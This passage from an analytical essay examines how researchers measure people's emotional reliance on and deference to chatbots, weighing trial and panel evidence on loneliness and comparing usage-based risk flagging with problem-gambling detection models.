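The labelling guide classifies the statement "you know better than me" as authority projection, repeated requests for approval as value judgements, and habitually carrying out the chatbot's suggestions as delegated action. Feeling better after a conversation doesn't fit any of these categories. A person can be attached to a chatbot without deferring to it, or defer to it without being attached. A widow may call a chatbot her dearest friend but laugh at its advice about money. Another person may ask it to settle every family quarrel, yet regard it as software and feel nothing when it is unavailable. A single score would give them similar totals and hide how little they have in common.

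Scoring attachment, reliance and delegated judgement separately also lets the researchers test whether the first two go with the third. If one score contained all three, they would be related by definition. In the Claude data, conversations with more severe reliance or attachment tended to have more distortion potential. But the same model produced all the ratings from the same transcript, so one dramatic sentence could raise several of them at once. The association would be more convincing if attachment were measured independently, for example with a questionnaire.

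The labelling guide defines dependency by how someone copes without the AI, so the length and intensity of a conversation alone don't count as evidence of it. An engineer might exchange 100 messages with Claude over a difficult design but still be able to finish it with a textbook and a colleague. Someone else might send four messages and mention in one that they couldn't choose lunch during yesterday's outage. Under the guide, the model should therefore rely on explicit evidence, such as reported distress, failed attempts to manage alone, or rejection of other help.

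Usage still affects the model's ratings, though, because the guide also gives most weight to frequency and stakes in choosing a severity level. Intensive use for support appeared in almost all the groups of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, although heavy use alone wasn't enough for the study to count someone as reliant. About a quarter of these conversations showed a collapsed support system, where other people were absent, estranged or rejected. Most showed some human support with gaps, and a smaller share showed robust support.

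### How well the labels match human judgement

To check the ratings, a human labeller rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gives 350 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the labeller in 260 (74%). It was one level away in another 77 and further off in 13, so 96% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Most of the study's results count only conversations on one side of the boundary between mild and moderate, so a one-level error can change whether a conversation is counted. There was only one labeller, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, which was sensible because such cases are rare, but the test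 therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise in ordinary traffic.

In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the initial screening also discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have marked moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Authority projection had one of the highest rates of exact agreement, but its results contain an obvious error. In the second most common type of case, users made the AI call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the scale is meant to detect. The researchers report these cases as classifier mistakes and present their figures as a broad picture of behaviour, not as precise rates.

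### Hard cases

If a man describes chest pain and a numb arm, and Claude tells him to call an ambulance, following that advice is no more worrying than taking it from a nurse. He is relying on medical knowledge he lacks to get what he already wants. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats it as normal to regard medical professionals as authorities. But the researchers also found users who asked the chatbot before eating, taking medicine or seeking care, over 50 to 200 or more exchanges, and who put off seeing a doctor because the AI answered sooner. Any one of those answers might have been sound, but the users' need for an answer each time was a problem.

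**Seeking reassurance about a decision already made.** A woman accepts a job in another city and then asks, "That was the right call, wasn't it?" She has used her own judgement and wants it confirmed. The labelling guide doesn't count the AI's agreement as distortion when the user has already formed the view. It does count the case of a professional who asks whether to send a client an update on Wednesday or Thursday, then at 11 a.m. or 3 p.m., while saying that his gut disagrees. Both want confirmation, but only he is setting his own view aside. Some people also ask the same question repeatedly, promise to stop, and then continue. The guide classes reassurance-seeking as delegated judgement rather than dependency, yet the study's results include these loops under dependency. The overlap is understandable, since someone who can't rest without another answer may be both deferring and dependent.

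**Asking permission to act.** Software that counted "can I" and "may I" would treat three different kinds of message alike. "Can I take ibuprofen with this antibiotic?" is worded as a request for permission, but it is a question about safety. "Can I text him, or will you be disappointed in me?" gives the chatbot a say in a decision that should be the user's. "May this servant speak, Master?" looks the most deferential but may be role-play with a character.

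The logs differ in how far they can separate these cases:

| Case | Times and message counts | One transcript | Conversations linked over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound medical advice | Cannot distinguish | Shows the question and any plan to see a doctor | Show whether the person asks before every meal or pill |
| Reassurance after a decision | Cannot distinguish | Distinguishes if the person states the decision before asking | Show whether the person keeps asking, or reverses the decision when the chatbot objects |
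| Permission to act | Cannot distinguish | Often distinguishes through the topic and wording, less reliably in role-play | Show whether everyday actions wait for an answer |

Linked conversations are the most informative, but the study of Claude examined each conversation separately. The study's guide describes people who return three times in a day or consult the AI over several months, but the model could detect these patterns only if the person mentioned them. Even linked records don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. If the woman with the new job had received a discouraging answer and gone anyway, that would be good evidence that she wasn't deferring, but such evidence never arises when a chatbot always agrees.

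### Trust in the four-week trial

The 2025 studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did not directly measure declining effort or deference. Their classifiers had no label for users handing a decision to the chatbot, and the trial's estimate of minutes did not account for message length. The "technology-dependent" pattern included requests for advice, but a request doesn't show whether the user followed the advice.

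The nearest result is the trial's finding that trust in the chatbot was linked to higher emotional dependence and problematic use. We would expect this if people who let a chatbot decide for them also come to need it. But the evidence is indirect, because trust is an attitude and deference is a behavior. An accountant may trust ChatGPT's explanation of tax law without ever asking it whether to have children. Someone who is frightened may also do whatever it suggests without much confidence that it is right.

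A later trial could measure deference directly. Participants could write down their own choice on a personal matter before consulting the chatbot, and researchers could record how often they switched to its recommendation and whether they still agreed with the switch a month later. People sometimes ask for advice because they are open to changing their minds, so whether they still agreed would matter as much as how often they switched.

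## Does use lead to reliance, or reliance to use?

In the four-week trial, trust in the chatbot and time spent with it were both associated with emotional dependence, but neither association shows which came first. Four explanations could account for the link between heavy use and poor outcomes, and the bereaved man from the opening example fits all of them. His evenings with the chatbot may have led him to stop ringing his brother. He may have been lonely already, which gave him more reason to talk to a chatbot. His wife's death may have caused him both to stop ringing his brother and to talk to the chatbot at 3 a.m., without either affecting the other. Or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was lonely, and each week with it may leave him lonelier and keener to go back.

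| Explanation | What a log should show | What should happen if he loses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes harm | Use grows, and signs of loneliness or dependence follow | He becomes less lonely |
| Lonely people use more (reverse causation) | Signs of loneliness from the first conversations, with use rising and falling after them | He stays lonely, or gets lonelier |
| Something else drives both (confounding) | Use and distress jump together after an event and fade together | Little changes |
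| Each feeds the other | Use and loneliness take turns rising | He improves somewhat, but whatever first made him lonely remains |

All four explanations predict that heavy users will, on average, be worse off than light users at any given moment. They can also account for a few months in which someone's use and emotional language rise together, the pattern an operator is most likely to notice. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the rising emotional cues in their small group of users.

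The order of events in a log doesn't show what caused what either, because loneliness appears there only once the user mentions it. A man who was already lonely, but spent his first month asking for recipes, would look as if the chatbot had made him lonely. The last column of the table is easier to test, since researchers can give people a chatbot or take one away.

### Three correlations from the trial

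Phang and colleagues use socialization, meaning contact with family and friends, to show how confusing these relationships can be. They report three Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socialization at the start, and time spent with ChatGPT | −0.09 |
| Time spent with ChatGPT, and change in socialization | −0.217 |
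| Socialization at the start, and change in socialization | −0.069 |

(The paper's sentence about −0.069 names time spent and change in socialization, which already have the figure of −0.217. The heading and the chart concern the starting level, so the sentence appears to contain a slip.)

People who started with few contacts tended to gain some, even though they used ChatGPT slightly more and heavier use went with losing contacts. If the starting number of contacts affected the change only through time spent, the expected correlation between the two would be −0.09 × −0.217, or about +0.02, which is so small that almost any other influence could outweigh it. Phang and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean outweighed it.

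Suppose 300 people all have the same usual level of social contact, 2.5 on the trial's scale from 0 to 5, and that level stays the same throughout. Their answers depend on the week they have had, so 100 score 2.0, 100 score 2.5 and 100 score 3.0. A month later, good and bad weeks are spread evenly across the three groups, so each group averages 2.5. The people who first scored 2.0 seem to have gained half a point, and those who first scored 3.0 seem to have lost half a point.

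The three correlations also allow a rough test of reverse causation. A partial correlation estimates how two quantities are related among people who are alike on a third. For time spent and change in socialization, among people with the same starting level, it is:

> (−0.217 − (−0.09 × −0.069)) / √((1 − 0.09²) × (1 − 0.069²)) ≈ −0.225

Allowing for the starting level of socialization therefore makes the link very slightly stronger. People who started with few contacts used ChatGPT more, but they also tended to gain contacts, so they can't explain why heavy users lost them. Reverse causation remains possible only if people's social lives were already shrinking when the study began, which a single starting score can't show. For example, someone who had just moved to a new city might report an average number of friends on the first day, then lose touch with them and talk to ChatGPT in the evenings.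 Time spent with ChatGPT also accounts for less than 5% of the variation in how socialization changed (0.217 squared).

### What the trial randomised

The trial randomly assigned participants to versions of ChatGPT, but they chose how long to talk, so its main finding about usage is a correlation. For example, falling out with her sister on day nine might lead a woman to talk to ChatGPT for an hour that night and also leave her still lonely on day 28, whichever of the nine groups she was in.

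To test the effect of duration, researchers would have to ask half the participants to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty, then compare the two groups, including the people who ignored the instruction.

The assigned conditions offer an indirect test. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest users. If it led people to use ChatGPT for longer, and longer use did harm, that group should have finished worse off. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the conditions, but this is weak evidence that longer use is harmless. If one group used ChatGPT half a standard deviation more than the others, the March 2025 estimates imply a difference in dependence of only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and groups of about 109 people are much too small to detect a difference of that size.

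### Giving people a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the comparison group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The study randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging.

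That is evidence against a large effect of three weeks' use on ordinary people. But a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and that people who did this reported a greater impact on their social lives. The researchers measured impact as the distance from the neutral midpoint on a scale from harmful to helpful, so someone who rated Replika's effect as very helpful scored the same as someone who rated it as very harmful. They also didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this part of the study is correlational.

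According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that daily use of a companion eased loneliness over a week, about as well as human interaction did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a random fellow student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the journal group for comparison, any improvement in the chatbot group might have seemed to come from the chatbot.

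*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) shows how a trial can account for a life event that might drive both chatbot use and distress. The trial randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup to either a session with a chatbot or questionnaires alone. The breakup can't explain a difference between the groups, because both had one. The trial reports a sustained reduction in distress after a single session, but the chatbot was built to change how people think about a breakup, and one session is very different from nightly use.

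### Changing how warm the chatbot is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) kept the schedule of conversations fixed and varied the chatbot's manner. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They could set its strength from −1 (formal and distant) to +1 (personal, with simulated emotions and claims of lived experience). They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

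Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by separation distress, meaning how sad people said they felt each week when the conversations ended. It was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models (positive doses) than with relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses). People given the relationship-seeking models also felt more understood and said they intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking model put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one with a dose of 0.28.

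The warm models became less appealing as attachment grew. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold models, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Separation distress rose over the month in all conditions, and more steeply with the warm models. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

As a behavioural measure, the researchers let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye averaged 65.6 on separation distress, against 35.9 for the rest. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to a model only once, and the odds of a goodbye were half as high, or roughly 28% of people if the 44% is the right benchmark. Some goodbyes therefore probably reflect politeness, although people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Goodbyes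 were most common with moderately warm models, but they were also fairly common with the coldest model, so warm and cold models did not differ significantly overall. The behavioural evidence only partly supports the questionnaire results.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a signal of dependency. That share is hard to interpret because about 25% would show this pattern if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking model was combined with emotional conversations.

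After a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may replace something better without doing direct harm.

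These results are good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment, but much weaker evidence that use harms well-being. They also pose a problem for inferring reliance from timestamps. Everyone followed the same schedule, so the timestamps would look much the same for someone who had grown attached to a warm model and someone who was merely tolerating a cold one.

### Taking the chatbot away

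Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when established users stop. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 addresses of common assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, that group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

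About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues during the break, which suggests that the chatbot had been replacing small requests for help that keep people in touch. But fewer than 8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in place of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

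The study is the most direct evidence that using a chatbot can make people lonelier, but the effect is small and the experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for longer may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, so anyone who couldn't bear to lose the chatbot probably didn't join.

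Daily time spent made no difference to how much people benefited from the break. If minutes of use caused the harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Everyone reported at least 15 minutes of use a day at the start, so the study can't compare them with very light users. But it suggests that use can cause some loneliness even if daily minutes aren't a good sign of who is affected.

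*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly found no clear link between frequency of use and loneliness among 168 people who used AI for company. However, each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. All the answers come from one survey, so they can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

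### Following the same people for a year

Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and those who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. These results are consistent with isolation and social chatbot use each increasing the other.

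The result depends on the measure. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

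*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that major life events did not predict later increases in chatbot use. A breakup was followed by weaker social connection, but not by more time with chatbots. This counts somewhat against the idea that life events drive both. However, Hedrih lists moving home, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent, but does not mention bereavement. The surveys were also four months apart, and only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time, so few participants can have had both a recent crisis and a chatbot to confide in.

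Panel results also depend on how the statistical model accounts for lasting differences between people. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, the original model fitted the data poorly, so the researchers revised it to let first-wave scores directly predict the same scores in the third wave. If a model accounts for too little of this stability, loneliness and chatbot use can seem to drive each other in people who are always rather lonely and always use chatbots a lot.

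*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to track people before and after they started using a companion app. It matched them with similar users who had not started using one, and subtracted the comparison group's change from theirs, a method called difference-in-differences. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a sample of nearly 2,000 Replika users, with posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. After first mentioning it, these users wrote more about relationships, but also used more language suggesting loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

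The method assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed in the same way. That assumption fails if people download the app because something has just gone wrong, and the study's interviews suggest that many do. According to HIIT's version of the university's announcement, users often report turning to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts can't account for a divorce that began last week. People may also first mention Replika on Reddit long after they start using it, perhaps when they are already struggling.

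Researchers have suggested how a vicious circle could work. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a researcher who compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which relieves loneliness for a while but lacks what people need for lasting well-being. For example, someone might get just enough relief each evening to put off ringing a friend.

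### When the service changes suddenly

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for everyone at once. Users don't choose the date, so private troubles that happen to coincide with the change are unlikely to explain a sudden reaction shared by thousands of them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Gazette*, describes work by De Freitas and colleagues on two such changes. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier model with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two services, written in the 30 days before and after each change.

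| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same Replika update, found that users' sense that the chatbot's identity had changed predicted mourning. Losing a feature seems to have hurt people partly because they felt they had lost somebody.

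These percentages are shares of posts, so they don't measure how common each reaction was among users. Contented users have little reason to write after an update, while one distressed person may write ten times. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are probably heavier users than average and may have fewer friends offline. OpenAI also restored the old model after protests, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, so the reaction in August 2025 can't show how people fare after a permanent loss.

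Emotional reliance includes distress at losing the chatbot, so these episodes are good evidence that some users were reliant. They don't show that use created the reliance in people who would otherwise have been fine, or that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve for things that did them good. Zhao's participants grew less lonely when they stopped, but they had agreed to a short break from what was mainly a work tool. Some Replika users, who had come for intimacy, took the sudden change as a romantic rejection.

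### Which explanations remain for which users

Zhao's experiment suggests that using a general assistant mostly for tasks probably makes people slightly lonelier, by replacing small exchanges with other people. Loneliness also seems to increase use, but the correlation of −0.09 suggests that this effect is small.

People who start using a companion chatbot at a researcher's request can become attached to it within a month, particularly if it is moderately warm. A large effect on their social lives in that time looks unlikely. Neither Guingrich and Graziano's trial nor Kirk's rules out small effects, or larger ones over years.

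Among people who seek out a chatbot for company, the evidence is strongest that loneliness leads to use. The panel study gives some evidence that use then adds to loneliness, but only on one of its two measures. Life events remain a serious rival explanation, because so many companion users say that a loss or a breakup led them to start using one.

Any of the four explanations could still hold for people who are severely lonely, recently bereaved (like the man whose wife died in January) or talking to a chatbot for hours every day. The trials included few such people, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

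## Can a usage pattern pick out a person at risk?

An operator that only wants to find people at risk could use a usage pattern as a marker without knowing why it correlates with risk. But the marker would have to be accurate for individuals, and a correlation across a whole group is little evidence of that.

### A significant correlation and a useful prediction

In the four-week trial, the correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and change in socialization was −0.217. Phang and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001, which means that a correlation this strong would turn up in fewer than one in 1,000 samples if the two quantities were unrelated. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a low p-value doesn't show that a correlation is strong, because significance also depends on sample size. With 981 participants, a correlation of 0.063 would pass the usual threshold of one in 20.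 The trial's correlation of −0.069 between starting socialization and later change passed that threshold but accounts for only 0.5% of the variation.

Time spent accounts for only about 4.7% of the variance in how socialization changed. The rest reflects other factors in people's lives and errors in measuring socialization.

Suppose an operator flagged the heaviest-using tenth of its users to find the tenth whose socialization had dropped the most. If usage and change in socialization were normally distributed and linearly related, about 18% of the people flagged would belong to that group, compared with 10% if people were flagged at random. Among about 98 people, the size of the trial's top tenth, that means roughly 18 correct flags and 80 wrong ones. About 35% of the heaviest users would have fared better on socialization than the median participant.

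Real usage is skewed, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. If a few very heavy users produced much of the correlation, flagging only them might work better than the illustration suggests, and flagging the users just below them might work worse. Phang and colleagues report the average change for each tenth of users, which doesn't show how many people in that tenth got worse.

A predictive model also needs testing on people whose data weren't used to build it, because it can learn patterns found only in its own sample. Phang and colleagues report associations among the people they studied but no predictions about people they had left out. They list as an open question whether observational data alone can show which users are more susceptible to a chatbot that exploits emotional cues.

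### When most flags are wrong

Researchers use three measures to describe a yes-or-no test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

A hypothetical service has one million users, of whom 0.15% are emotionally reliant. This rate is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week, used here as if it were the true rate of reliance. The operator has a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which would be very good for this field.

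The test flags 1,200 of the 1,500 reliant users. It also flags 5% of the other 998,500 users, or 49,925 people, so only about 2.3% of the people it flags are reliant.

A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be correct where the condition is more common. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) puts problem gambling at about 1.4% of adults but about 16% of people who gamble on online casino games or slots, so the table includes those rates too.

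| Share of users with the condition | Correct flags per million users | Wrong flags per million users | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2.3% |
| 1.4% | 11,200 | 49,300 | 18.5% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 45.7% |
| 16% | 128,000 | 42,000 | 75.3% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by 16 (80% divided by 5%). If 0.15% of users have the condition, the odds start at about 1 to 666, and a flag raises them to only about 1 to 42. For half the flags to be right at that rate, with the same sensitivity, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 830 unaffected users.

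An operator might therefore screen only a high-risk group, such as the users of a companion app. If 5% of that group were reliant, nearly half the flags would be right. But this calculation uses the table's specificity of 95%, and specificity may well be lower in such a group. Contented companion users also chat every night and call the chatbot "darling", so they are harder to distinguish from reliant users than people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets are. Narrower screening also misses some people. An operator that screened only heavy users, for example, would miss the man with the racing heart.

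### What gambling records can predict

Gambling researchers have worked on the same problem for longer and with better data. Online gambling companies record every bet and deposit, and researchers can compare these records with players' answers to an established questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Its nine questions cover topics such as borrowing money to gamble, chasing losses and feeling stressed about gambling. A score of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling.

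Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, built one model for French poker players and people who bet on horses and sports, and another for lottery and scratch-game players. They got questionnaire answers from 1% to 2% of the people they emailed and matched the answers to account records.

The first model used 22 measures, including the number of bets, money wagered, losses, deposits, withdrawals and days of play. Two more were rough signs that a player was chasing losses: three deposits within 12 hours, and a deposit within an hour of a bet. Session length was left out because it was impractical to compute for so many players.

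The researchers built each model on 80% of the players and tested it on the rest. Their main measure of accuracy was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen problem gambler gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen player who isn't one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Result on the held-out players | Poker, horse and sports betting | Lotteries and scratch games |
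|---|---|---|
| Players tested | 1,472 | 1,016 |
| Problem gamblers among them | 110 (7.5%) | 11 (1.1%) |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 55% |
| Specificity | 78% | 91% |
| Correct flags | 83 | 6 |
| Wrong flags | 300 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 21.7% | 6.3% |

Even the better model was wrong about nearly four in five of the people it flagged. The lottery model's test included only 11 cases, far fewer than the other model's, so its true AUROC could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.59 to 0.93.

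Of the 300 players the first model wrongly flagged, 208 still reported less severe gambling problems, and 92 reported none. Those errors might be acceptable if a company is only sending a leaflet about deposit limits, but not if it is closing accounts.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how many people have a condition, so it doesn't reflect the trouble with rare ones. An alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average positive predictive value as a model flags more of the true cases. When Perrot and colleagues tested the first model within the 80% of players used to build it, the AUROC was 0.83 but the precision-recall figure was only 0.33, compared with about 0.07 for random flagging. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, reviewed 31 academic studies and found that only three reported the precision-recall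 figure. They also looked at 11 commercial systems but couldn't assess them because the public descriptions gave too little detail.

Most of the 31 studies in the review matched behaviour to harm over the same period, so they detected problems that already existed. When researchers did try to predict harm, they usually looked one day ahead. The studies therefore offer few methods that a chatbot operator could use to predict, for example, that a widower will withdraw from his family.

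### Accuracy over time and across groups

Perrot and colleagues drew their test players from the same surveys as the players used to build the models, which is an easier test than using players from a new year or country. Murch, Kairouz and French (2023), in *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, ran a harder test by re-evaluating two existing models after 30 months. They also looked for possible causes of any decline in accuracy and ways to restore it. A chatbot marker would need such checks more often. A new model, memory feature or voice mode can change how everyone uses the service within weeks, so a threshold set in March may mean something different in June.

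Newer gambling studies have used shorter records. According to a research summary from the University of Sydney, models using 30 days of account data did about as well as models using six months, which would allow screening soon after a customer registers. In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) also used data from the 30 days before a questionnaire, for 1,611 people who played lotteries, casino games and bingo or bet on sports.

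To find out how accurate a detection tool should be, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to each judge 36 imaginary tools. From the ratings, the researchers derived a minimum standard for real use of about 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity, though this is the average of the tools their analysis classed as acceptable, so it isn't strictly a minimum. Few published systems reached it. Perrot's first model would meet the standard, but the lottery model would fall short on sensitivity.

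The participants saw error rates but were not told how common gambling problems are. If 0.15% of a million chatbot users were at risk, the participants' standard would produce about 1,106 correct flags and 305,641 wrong ones. Nearly a third of all users would be flagged, and fewer than four in 1,000 flags would be correct.

They also marked tools down for working better on one age group than another. Almost none of the published gambling systems had been checked for this. Chatbots could easily have the same problem, for example if teenagers use affectionate language more freely than older adults do.

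### Money lost and time spent

Gambling records show harm more directly than chatbot logs do. Losing money is itself a harm, so a company that sees a customer lose €3,000 in a month has seen part of the damage, even if it doesn't know whether the customer can afford the loss. An hour of chatting does harm only if it displaces something, such as sleep or a call to a relative, and the log doesn't show what the person would otherwise have done.

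In Perrot's first model, money wagered and the number of bets were more important for detecting low-risk gambling, while deposits helped more with detecting serious problems. Perrot and colleagues suggest that wagers mostly reflect how much someone takes part, whereas deposits are money that has left their bank account. Time spent with a chatbot seems closer to wagers because it also measures participation. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) used more specific signs with 1,287 casino players, including running an account down to zero and depositing repeatedly in one session. These signs have no obvious chatbot equivalent.

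Money has an advantage as a marker partly because the PGSI asks about it. Behaviour that doesn't involve money can also be informative. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) used data from three platforms in six countries to predict which players would block themselves from gambling for a period. The models still worked when applied to other countries, using markers that don't rely on amounts of money. A chatbot operator could try to predict account deletion in the same way. But Marionneau and colleagues point out that only a small minority of people with gambling problems exclude themselves, and that some people do so for other reasons.

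Gambling researchers also broadly agree on which questionnaire to use, unlike chatbot researchers. Most of the young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent on existing scales. A model trained on those scales would learn not to flag such people, and would be marked correct when tested against the same scales.

### Combining several markers

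If single markers are weak, an operator could require several at once. Suppose that long hours, night-time use and frequent requests for support each appear in 40% of reliant users and 10% of everyone else. One marker multiplies the odds of reliance by four, and all three together multiply them by 64 if the markers are independent within each group. At a base rate of 0.15%, the positive predictive value is 0.6% with one marker and 8.8% with all three.

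However, only 6.4% of reliant users would show all three markers, so the operator would find 96 of its 1,500. It could find more by flagging people with any two markers, but it would also wrongly flag more people.

The larger problem is that the errors are correlated. The night-shift nurse revising for an exam has long hours, late sessions and complaints about her supervisor, all because of the same job and exam. In the trial, long use and emotional labels also occurred together, partly because the classifiers were biased towards long conversations. If the three markers always appeared together, the second and third would add no information, and the positive predictive value would stay at 0.6%. The value for real markers lies somewhere between the two figures, and estimating it requires data on actual users.

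A good statistical model accounts for these overlaps, so the same evidence isn't counted more than once. Perrot's first model combined 22 overlapping measures in this way, and its positive predictive value was 21.7%, about three times the rate of problem gambling among the players tested. That is clearly better than guessing, but far too low to identify individuals with confidence.

A marker that fails for different reasons from the others would help most. Asking users how they would feel if the service closed for a week would probably add more than a fourth measure of activity, although someone ashamed of the answer may not be honest.

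### Comparing people with their own past

An operator can also look for changes from a person's usual behaviour, which avoids flagging people whose habits are unusual but stable. Eight of the 22 measures in Perrot's first model compared a player's recent activity with that of the previous three months. The researchers ranked individual measures by importance but did not report how much worse the model would do without these eight.

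Comparing people with their own past requires a history of use. Perrot and colleagues had to exclude 1,134 of the 9,306 people who answered the first survey because their accounts were less than four months old. The method would therefore miss new chatbot users when a habit may be forming. Among lottery players, the calculations worked for only one such measure, the number of deposits. The Sydney finding that six months of data added little to 30 days suggests that a longer history helps little, at least in gambling, though it doesn't directly test comparisons with a person's own past.

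Monitoring for change also means testing the same people repeatedly. If a weekly test has 95% specificity and its errors are independent from week to week, about 93% of people with no problem will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. If the errors persist, fewer people will be affected, but the same ones will be flagged every week. An operator could wait for several flags in a row, which would reduce the independent errors but not the persistent ones.

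### Split use and shared accounts

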